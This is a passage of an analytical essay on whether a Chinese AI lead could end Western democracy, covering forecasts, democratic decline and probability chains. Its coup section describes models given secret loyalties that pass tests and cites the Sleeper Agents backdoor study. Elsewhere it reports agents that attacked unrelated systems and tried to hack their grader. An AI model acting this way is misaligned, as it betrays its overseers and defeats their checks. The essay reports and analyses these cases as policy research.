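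Dictators also struggle to get honest information. In 1958 Chinese officials, afraid to disappoint Mao, reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. AI advisers might repeat the problem if the party trained them on censored material, or if they learned to flatter, which Amodei lists among the faults of existing models. People who knew a machine was reading their messages would also start to lie in private.

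But a ruler could equally learn more from AI than from frightened officials, and the leadership could keep an uncensored model for its own use. Bad information doesn't reliably end dictatorships either. Mao stayed in power after the Great Leap Forward famine, and North Korea's ruling family kept power through a famine in the 1990s. Bad information is a good reason to expect a locked-in regime to govern badly, but a much weaker reason to expect it to fall, unless it has competitors that govern better.

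Free and powerful countries abroad are probably the most important remaining obstacle. Caplan argued that totalitarian states need loyal successors, but future leaders who see freer and richer countries may lose faith in the system. Foreign governments can also shelter exiles, broadcast news, help opponents avoid surveillance, and threaten a regime with defeat if it falls too far behind. All of this would be much harder if China had overwhelming military power and used it to silence or subdue those governments.

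### Permanent in China or permanent everywhere

To make its rule at home more secure, the CCP would only need AI good enough to watch and control its own population, even if American models were better. The party has already governed for 77 years, longer than most dictatorships. According to Geddes and colleagues, 16 communist countries existed in 1988, and China was one of only five whose regimes survived the upheavals of the next few years. Much longer CCP rule is therefore quite plausible, and permanent rule, which would be a terrible loss for about a sixth of humanity, is at least conceivable.

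Permanent rule over the West would also require every earlier step in the chain. *AI-tocracy* provides evidence only about the last step, and only in a country where the party already controls the police, courts and telephone companies. To do the same in France, Beijing would need to install its own systems there or find French rulers who would run them for it. It would also have to stop every other strong country from helping the French resist.

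Longer CCP rule could still affect the West indirectly. If nothing could remove the party, Western governments could no longer hope that the rivalry would end as the Cold War did, with a change of heart among the other side's leaders. They would have to deter successive Chinese leaders for as long as the party lasted, and one of those leaders might gain a decisive advantage or want to use it.

Amodei also fears a world like that of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three evenly matched tyrannies oppress their own people and an endless war helps keep them all in power. He argues that a balance of power between governments would not help their citizens, who would have no powerful AI of their own. Open-weight models weaken this argument slightly, since a dissident can run one on a private computer, but a state with millions of chips and control of the network would still have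 an enormous advantage.

Rival blocs might try to undermine each other. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, and Beijing would presumably do the same to its rivals. Such efforts might stop any regime from becoming permanent, but they could also make the West less safe by increasing the party's fear that the United States wants to overthrow it. Amodei also suggests an international taboo that would treat the worst uses of AI surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. It might influence smaller countries, but it would be hard to enforce against a nuclear-armed state.

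In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, no country is free. If the West kept roughly level with China in AI, and Western governments and companies did not use the same tools to control their own citizens, people under Chinese rule would still have a free society to compare with their own and some hope of outside help.

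## How liberal democracy could be lost without a Chinese lead

Western societies could lose their freedom to their own rulers or to AI that nobody controls, even if China never led in AI. These dangers affect how much harm can be attributed to Chinese control, because that harm is the difference between a world in which China leads and the world people would otherwise get.

Suppose, for illustration, that the West had a 10% chance of permanently losing liberal democracy if China led in AI and a 4% chance if America led. A Chinese lead would then add six percentage points of risk, not ten. If the chance under American leadership were also 10%, a Chinese lead would add no risk.

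### Power seized at home

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided clashing with the crowd outside. Enough members got into the chamber to vote martial law down, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this kind of protection. They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys no one else, leaving nobody who might hesitate. Someone inside an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it passes every test but serves one person when the chance comes. If the army and the ministries then bought that model, the plotter would have agents in all of them. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves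 and use its skill in hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design to gain enough power to stage a coup.

Davidson outlined three ways this might happen in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-run force, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, thinks that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that they could succeed even in established democracies.

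Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so most of this is reasoning about future technology. There is some experimental evidence that secret loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The models had no plans of their own, but the experiment suggests that a company could miss a loyalty that an employee had hidden in a model.

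Plotters in Washington would face far fewer obstacles to taking power over Americans than the CCP would, because they would not have to overtake anyone in AI or defeat a nuclear deterrent. But their power would not reach as far at first, since countries such as Denmark and Australia would still govern themselves after an American coup unless the plotters used the same AI against them. Democracies can take precautions that a one-party state would probably refuse. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

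In January, Amodei ranked democracies second and AI companies fourth in his list of threats, partly on the same argument. He wrote that AI tools need so few people to run them that a government could get around the safeguards that keep armies and intelligence services from acting against citizens, and that some of these safeguards are already eroding. He compared well-armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. AI companies, he wrote, lack a state's legitimacy but could use their products to "brainwash" their many users.

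Amodei ranked these actors by their access to AI, their political power and their record of repression. By the first two criteria, the US government and Silicon Valley companies threaten someone living in the West at least as much as the Chinese government does. The main reason to put the CCP first is its record of repression, and a list of threats to Western democracy alone might have a different order. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that AI could suddenly give someone enormous power while bypassing democratic oversight. He proposed requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation.

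### Democratic decline already under way

Elected leaders can also weaken a democracy without AI. V-Dem's index of liberal democracy runs from 0 to 1 and covers courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as elections. V-Dem reported that the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, about three times the next-largest fall that year. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 show a bigger one-year drop, and the biggest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

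*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes the United States as an electoral democracy, not a liberal one, for the first time in over 50 years. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections but weaker limits on the government. The report's measure of how well the legislature restrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year fall on the report's main index. Five of those falls came with military coups, and the sixth came when Tunisia's president seized extra powers.

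The decline in Europe is slower. Nord and colleagues count seven EU members and Britain among the countries becoming less democratic. Croatia, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia and Britain are new to the list. They also now classify Britain as an electoral democracy, though Britain and the United States are both close enough to the boundary that they might be liberal democracies.

Experts, usually five or more for each question, make the judgements behind these scores, and V-Dem's range for the United States in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that expert ratings may have become too pessimistic, because more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, show little global decline. The American scores for the conduct of elections still describe 2024, so they don't reflect any change in 2025. The size of the fall is uncertain,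 but only a very large error could account for all of it.

The American decline can still be reversed. Voters can still remove their leaders, and some countries have recovered from similar declines. Nord and colleagues list Poland among the countries that have begun to recover. But the decline weakens a premise of the argument about China, that an American lead would put AI in the hands of a liberal democracy. A weak legislature would also be less able to stop a president from misusing AI. Domestic decline could also make Chinese influence easier. Roughly seven in ten Americans are dissatisfied with how their democracy works, according to the Pew Research Center, and in other surveys dissatisfied people were more open to authoritarian powers.

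### Losing control of AI

AI could end democratic government without serving any human ruler if its developers lost control of it. Fear of China could make this more likely by persuading companies and governments to hurry. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down but makes a disaster less likely if that team wins. Teams take more risks the more they mind a rival winning.

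American politics has some of these features. President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Western companies do not fully control the AI they already have. In his September essay, Amodei described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little damage, but he feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

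A coup could also lead to a loss of control over AI. One reader argued in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely and would have few humans left to help restrain it.

**Tegmark's objection.** In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and delay its rivals' access to it. The entente would use its lead to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that joined. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that autumn in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that researchers were much closer to building such AI than to knowing how to control it, so that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, even the country that finished first would lose. He wanted each government,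 out of self-interest, to stop its own companies from building AI that people can't control, while allowing AI tools that they can.

Bauschard raises a similar question about Amodei's more recent argument, asking why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make factories, alliances and minerals irrelevant. The question is hardest to answer for people who expect both a decisive Chinese advantage and AI that reliably obeys. However, Tegmark's conclusion depends on researchers not finding a way to control AI. If they found one in time, it would matter a great deal who had the AI.

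**How much time a lead gives.** The usual reply to Tegmark is that a large Western lead would give developers time to be careful. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two, spent on making AI safe, could greatly reduce the danger. The usual estimate of the American lead is seven months. ChinaTalk would add two months to that, because American companies often hold back their best models.

If Chinese labs kept going at full speed, American labs could delay their progress by no more than the length of their lead before China caught up. With a seven-month lead, for example, they would stay ahead for 14 months at half speed or 28 months at three-quarters speed. In both cases, they would have delayed their progress by only seven months by then. Amodei's year or two of delay would therefore require China to slow down too.

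According to ChinaTalk, America would probably keep its lead if its companies slowed down, because Chinese labs depend on following American work. They distil American models, copy proven methods and buy training data after it has become cheap. Without this help, they might be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies delayed each release by six months, Chinese labs would have older models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting the compute that American companies use would reduce the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that America could slow down somewhat without an agreement with China and still stay ahead.

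It is less certain that American companies would use the time. InfoCom reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. More than 100 additional employees are due to move to safety work. But American models have been ahead for years, and Amodei says that progress has sped up drastically since the summer.

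*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) suggests five principles for American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to build its successors. The government could block the training or use of models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities. One 90-day wait would fit within a seven-month lead over China, but repeated waits would use up that lead if China did not slow down.

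Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He argues that the tighter export controls Anthropic wants would preserve the American lead and so give companies room to be careful. He also supports coordination with Beijing on safety and has welcomed a new hotline for reporting AI incidents. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that any agreement would have to deal with the risk of secret cheating.

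Beijing objects to this combination. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof" that America wants technological hegemony. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The two aims are in tension, but governments have pursued both before. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and Washington and Moscow still agreed in 1972 to limit their nuclear weapons.

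Some American critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Amodei also opposes a pause because of AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, so his answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

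### Would a Chinese-led future be worse?

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025), Oscar Delaney concludes that an American lead is better, but doubts that ordinary life under the CCP would be as bad as many people fear. He suggests that rulers who could not lose power would have less reason to censor speech, because they could stop a violent revolt with drones. Advanced AI might also prevent economic disasters like the Great Leap Forward. He tentatively expects most people's welfare to be fairly high.

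The evidence for this milder repression is thin, and Delaney accepts that secure authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control. China became less harsh after Mao, but the party tightened its control of lawyers, journalists and activists after 2012, even though the economy was growing quickly and no organised opposition threatened the party. Delaney also judges the future mainly by the welfare of the people, or digital minds, who might live in it, and he says the outlook is considerably worse for anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.

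Delaney prefers an American lead mainly for a reason close to Aschenbrenner's, that open societies are better at discovering their mistakes. He credits them with most of the recent progress in the treatment of women, minorities and animals. He thinks Taiwan's liberal record suggests that the problem is the party's rule rather than Chinese culture. He adds that fewer people in China work on the danger of uncontrollable AI, and that a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, so both countries would race. The size of the current gap supports his prediction of a race. His argument about moral progress depends on America remaining open.

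Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital currency, questions that assumption in a reply to Delaney's essay. He argues that the Western model of government may not survive powerful AI, wherever the AI is built. Copies of one central AI would share the same aims, so they would waste less effort on conflict than independent people and firms. Economic competition would then favour central control and remove the variety of values on which liberal societies depend. He also worries that groups in the West could break away with vast computing power and make their own rules. He considers a future dominated by the CCP and one dominated by the West both incredibly risky. He is torn between them, but "may actually slightly prefer" the CCP's, despite his family's history with the party.

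Delaney answers that a far more complicated economy might still need markets. Nobody can test this directly, but oil is a partial comparison because it lets a government become rich without much work from its citizens. Countries that depend on oil tend to be less democratic, which supports Wei Dai's view. However, Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions might therefore survive AI too, although oil never replaced Norway's workers, soldiers and officials.

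Wei Dai also pointed out that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West, and feared what people with such beliefs might do with advanced AI. David Althaus replied with an online survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. About 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme and endless punishment, compared with 10 to 14% of Americans. Wei Dai doubted that the Chinese participants had answered as carefully, though one of the researchers said the main results held up when they included inattentive participants. We can't tell from such a survey what a government would do.

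**Party control as a safeguard.** Some people who fear runaway AI see an advantage in the CCP's determination to keep power, because a party that tolerates no rival might act quickly against an AI that looked like one. According to a reader's comment below Delaney's essay, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, met a member of China's Politburo and came away thinking that China was more likely than the United States to act against the danger of an AI takeover.

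China has the means to intervene. Since 2023 companies have needed a government security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. Courts have also ruled that firms cannot dismiss workers merely because AI can do their jobs, which slows the technology's adoption. But the assessments are largely about political content and the rulings protect employment, so neither shows that Beijing would stop a valuable system because it might escape control.

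The first weeks of Covid-19 are evidence of how the party handles a new danger. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a dangerous illness. On 23 January the government sealed off the city of 11 million people. It acted forcefully once its leaders decided to, but officials had suppressed warnings that might have led those leaders to act sooner. If an AI were improving itself, a similar delay might leave too little time to respond. American companies also have reasons to hide bad news, but outside evaluators investigated the OpenAI incident and the public learned of it.

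Chinese caution would also do little good if American companies kept developing more advanced AI. It would matter most if China led or if both governments agreed to stop. Because America leads now, the Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing power is a stronger reason to seek an agreement with Beijing than to want China to win.

### How the comparison changes the answer

Aschenbrenner and others who most fear a Chinese lead tend to compare it with a West that stays free, so they attribute nearly all the danger to China. Amodei compares it with democracies that might misuse AI but that courts and voters can still restrain, so he wants both an American lead and limits on what American governments and companies may do with AI. Wei Dai expects AI to transform Western government even without a Chinese lead, which leaves little difference between the two outcomes. Tegmark thinks it doesn't matter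 who wins the race if it ends in uncontrollable AI.

The answer also depends on whose democracy is at stake. If Beijing used an AI lead to occupy Taiwan, the Taiwanese would lose their free elections, and that loss would be serious however much American institutions had declined. For Americans, it is far less clear that Beijing is the greater threat, because their own government has much more direct power over them.

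In the illustration of 10% and 4%, if hurrying cut the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points, it would reduce the risk of permanent loss by 20% of the six-point difference, or 1.2 points. If hurrying also raised the chance of losing control of AI by more than 1.2 points, it would make permanent loss more likely overall. Restricting China's access to chips could protect the American lead without hurrying American labs, which is why Amodei, Delaney and Mowshowitz all support such restrictions. But the restrictions may make Beijing less willing to agree to slow down.

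## What forecasts say and how to put a probability on the claim

The 10% and 4% in that illustration are invented. Forecasters have published probabilities for related questions, such as whether large democracies will become authoritarian or whether China will attack Taiwan. But the most closely related forecasts don't assume a Chinese lead in AI, so anyone who wants a probability for the claim itself has to combine separate judgements about each step.

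### The nearest forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. When Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it had 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. About 60 superforecasters, who have records of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

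For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Two are now, China and Russia. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. If AI progressed rapidly, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of those eight would turn authoritarian and a 5% chance that the total among the ten would reach five or more. "Rapid" means that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

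The institute used the definition of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that scores countries from 0 to 10 on democracy and classes those at 4 or below as authoritarian. This is a demanding test, since the United States scored 7.85 in 2024 and even Turkey scored slightly above 4. But V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy for several years, so on its definition one of the eight countries is already an autocracy.

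When the institute did not specify how fast AI would progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number of authoritarian states to stay about the same. But someone whose middle estimate is two such states can still see a fair chance of four, so we can't tell from the two results how much of the 25% comes from rapid AI.

More importantly, the question assumes rapid AI progress, not a Chinese lead. Experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression, which any government could use against its own citizens. The 25% is closer to an estimate of the danger democracies face with or without a Chinese lead. The forecast also concerns only two countries out of eight, and a country that is authoritarian in 2040 might recover by 2050.

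### What foreign policy experts expect

In November and December 2025 the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries. About half were American, and roughly three-quarters were over 50. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 4% expected China to be the world's dominant power in 2036, and only 7% expected the United States to be. About nine in ten thought the two would still be competing. Most (58%) expected China to have the leading economy, but nearly three-quarters expected America to have the leading armed forces. In technological innovation, 47% expected America to lead and 44% expected China to.

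Most respondents therefore expected something like a setback for the West, and hardly any expected Chinese dominance. They were more pessimistic about democracy. According to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, 44% expected the current global decline of democracy to deepen into a "democratic depression", while 24% expected a revival.

In the same publication, two of the council's economists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, say they think the respondents are very likely wrong about China's economy. If both countries kept growing at their 2025 rates, China would not overtake America until 2041.

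Between April and June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, collected 362 responses on whether two or three actors, or dozens, would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% leaned towards a few and 54% towards dozens, with only 10% near the middle. This bears on the sole-lead scenario because China could hardly have such systems to itself if dozens of countries and companies could build them.

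But answers varied widely with age. Of respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected a few actors to keep control, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. The 65-and-over group was the largest, so a younger sample might have produced the opposite majority.

### Opinions and scored forecasts

Surveys like these measure how many people hold an opinion, not how likely they think an event is. In the Atlantic Council survey, 70% agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. If each of those people put the chance at 55% and everyone else put it at 10%, the average estimate would be about 42%.

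In a scored forecast, people give a probability for a precisely defined event by a fixed date, and somebody later checks what happened. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) listed a consensus probability of 1% that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the six months to 1 June 2026. A common score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Without an attack, a forecast of 1% would score 0.0001 and one of 70% would score 0.49. With an attack, the 1% forecast would score 0.98. Readers can use scores from hundreds of questions to judge whose probabilities to trust.

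A risk of 1% in every six months adds up to about 18% over ten years, and to more if the risk rises as China's forces grow. The RAND forecasters and the Atlantic Council's respondents may therefore disagree less than the 1% and 70% suggest, though they probably still disagree a lot.

People who answer opinion surveys lose nothing by being wrong, and the results can change a lot between surveys. In the Atlantic Council's previous survey, 48% expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. A year later, 22% did. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist, suggested that people had become less worried about Russia using one in Ukraine. That may be right, but a ten-year risk should not fall by half in a year unless a great deal has changed. The two surveys may also have reached different people.

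### How far to trust the forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than chance and often worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue. Those who explained events with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field. Tetlock's later tournaments identified "superforecasters" who did much better, but mostly on questions that were resolved within about a year.

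He and his colleagues have also checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. They report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no advantage. A nuclear programme takes years and leaves traces, whereas borders often change in a sudden crisis. The end of democracy in a Western country would probably resemble a border change, so expertise may help less in predicting that step than in predicting developments in chips or submarines.

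**Underestimates of AI.** In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about disasters up to the year 2100. They argued for months, but their views on AI barely converged. Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but the institute has checked some of the shorter-term ones. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups underestimated progress on three AI tests. The superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%, but it did so in July 2025. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on these early questions and how dangerous they thought the century would be, so the results don't show which side is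 right about the long run.

The LEAP panel has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted, although the test had only 15 problems at the time and the model had solved five. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. A model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

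If the panel is too slow on AI, its forecasts for rapid progress deserve more attention than its unconditional ones. That wouldn't mean it also underestimates the political harm. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who were right about the technology have often been wrong about politics. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, correctly predicted chatbots that reason in writing and work as agents. He also expected a large surge in AI propaganda, and now says he was probably wrong about AI changing people's political views. *AI 2027*, which his group published in 2025, has been roughly on track about the technology. But it wrongly forecast that China would pool its AI labs and chips by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai still compete with each other. The mistake matters because pooling is one of the main ways China could overcome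 its chip shortage.

**The disputed LEAP result.** In its first LEAP report, the institute said that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had asked them what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" and "moderate" as the closest description of the world. An expert certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate" would have answered 23%, while believing that "rapid" had no chance of being the most popular choice. Readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected its wording. Some also complained that even the slow scenario described very capable AI, which left no suitable answer for people who expected less.

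The 23% is a predicted share of votes, so multiplying it by the 25% chance that two more democracies fall under rapid progress does not give the chance of both.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrations, not estimates. If China already has the sole lead in powerful AI, the probability of permanent loss is the product of the probabilities of the other four steps in the chain, each judged as if the earlier steps had happened.

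| Step | Low value | Belief behind it | High value | Belief behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.1 | Nuclear weapons still deter, and defenders adapt | 0.7 | Years of superhuman research defeat both |
| Hostile use | 0.2 | Beijing's aims stay limited | 0.8 | Its aims grow with its power |
| Political collapse | 0.2 | Old, rich democracies give way on policy but keep elections | 0.8 | Occupation or coercion ends self-government |
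| Permanence | 0.2 | A later generation recovers its freedom | 0.9 | Machines enforce the regime and no free country can help |
| All four | 0.08% | | About 40% | |

The high result is about 500 times the low one, although the two values for any single step differ by a factor of seven at most. Two people can therefore make reasonable estimates that differ moderately at every step, and one will conclude that the danger is negligible while the other puts it close to 50%.

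Milder definitions of ruin require fewer of the steps in the table. For China to subordinate the West or do worse, only the first two have to happen, and the probability of that is 2% with the low values and 56% with the high ones. With the low values, subordination or worse is therefore 25 times as likely as permanent loss. These figures assume that China leads. Without that assumption, each figure is multiplied by the chance that it will. If that chance were 10%, the probability of permanent loss would be 0.008% with the low values and 4% with the high ones.

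Someone who can't choose between the two sets of values might average the results. Giving each set equal weight produces 20%, and giving the high set a weight of only 5% still produces about 2%, which is 26 times the low result. Nearly all of the average comes from the high set, so deciding how much weight that set deserves matters far more than making the low values more precise.

### Three errors in the arithmetic

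The steps tend to succeed or fail together because they share a cause, so treating them as independent can make the answer far too low. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be overwhelmingly powerful, and that each of the four steps has a probability of 0.8 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. The average for each step is 0.45, and multiplying four of those gives about 4%. But the true probability is about 20%, which is half of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 plus a negligible amount from the other case.

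An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. If fear makes Beijing aggressive, an overwhelming and secure lead might make hostile use less likely. A forecaster can allow for both possibilities by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and by imagining that world in some detail before choosing a number.

Leaving out alternative routes also makes the total too low. A Chinese lead might end liberal democracy somewhere even if Beijing never decided to end it. A frightened Western government could take emergency powers and never give them up, or a war over Taiwan could escalate. If the main chain had a probability of 2% and two other routes had 1% each, the total would be nearly 4%. The sum should include only routes that a Chinese lead makes more likely.

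A sceptic can also split almost any claim into so many steps that it looks improbable. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later called the forecast a mistake. People rarely give any step a probability above 80% or 90%, so adding steps lowers the overall probability even when some of them are nearly certain. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% overall, while ten at 95% give 60%.

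But not splitting the claim at all is also risky, because a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its event was a special case of the first group's. It is easy to make the same mistake with stories about a Chinese AI lead that move smoothly from data centres to world dictatorship. Splitting the claim into four or five steps, each of which could clearly fail, seems a fair compromise.

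### Questions that would separate believers from doubters

Believers and doubters could argue about the values in the table for years, so it would help more to find events, observable within a few years, that would change their minds. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried something similar in 2020. It wrote three scenarios about the AI industry and tension between America and China, then broke them into measurable questions for a crowd of forecasters (Axios, *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, 2020).

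A conditional tree is a more systematic version. It starts with a distant question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and branches into nearer events that would raise or lower the answer. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested the method in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters and turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

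The best questions ask about events that are reasonably likely to happen and would change someone's mind a lot. Suppose a doubter gives permanent loss a 10% chance, and an event with a 20% chance of happening would raise that estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would move the estimate by eight points on average (a 20% chance of moving 20 points plus an 80% chance of moving five). If an event would raise the estimate to 90% but had only a one in a thousand chance of happening, the average move would be less than a fifth of a point.

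Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of the most informative was whether AI systems would do serious administrative harm to a population, for instance by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. But only eight people rated the questions. Even the best question scored about 6% of the maximum, so a single event is unlikely to settle the argument about China either.

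The following six questions would test different steps in the chain.

1. By 31 December 2029, will a model from a company based in mainland China have held first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index for 180 days in a row? Epoch AI's published scores decide, and a tie does not count.
2. By 31 December 2028, will China's government have put most of the AI chips of at least three of Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai under one state-run project? The answer is yes if Beijing announces it or if Reuters and the Financial Times both report it as fact.
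3. By 31 December 2032, will the American, British or French government have stated in a public document that China can track its missile submarines on patrol? Leaks and anonymous briefings do not count.
4. By 31 December 2030, will a G7 country or Australia have repealed or suspended a law on elections, the press or foreign interference within a year of new Chinese restrictions on its trade or access to technology? Beijing must have complained publicly about that law beforehand.
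5. Will V-Dem's annual report for 2035 class any G7 country as an autocracy? Each forecaster answers twice, once assuming that the first question resolves as yes and once assuming that it resolves as no.
6. By 31 December 2030, will Chinese police or soldiers have used armed robots or drones to break up a protest? At least two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse must have verified it.

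The first question includes the 180-day rule because a brief Chinese lead would prove little. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has predicted that a Chinese lab will top a major public ranking, but says this would not settle the race. The second question tests whether Beijing is trying to direct the technology as closely as the strongest form of the claim requires.

A yes to the third question would be strong evidence against relying on nuclear deterrence. A no would be weaker evidence, since a navy that knew its submarines were exposed would try to keep that secret. The fourth question is perhaps the most useful in the near term. Australia kept its foreign interference laws under this kind of pressure, so if a richer country with better alternatives gave way, doubters would have to reconsider both what Beijing wants and what pressure can achieve. The sixth would show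 whether machines were starting to replace people who might refuse an order, though one incident would be far from a robot police force.

The fifth is closest to the claim, because the difference between a forecaster's two answers shows roughly how much of the danger they attribute to a Chinese lead.

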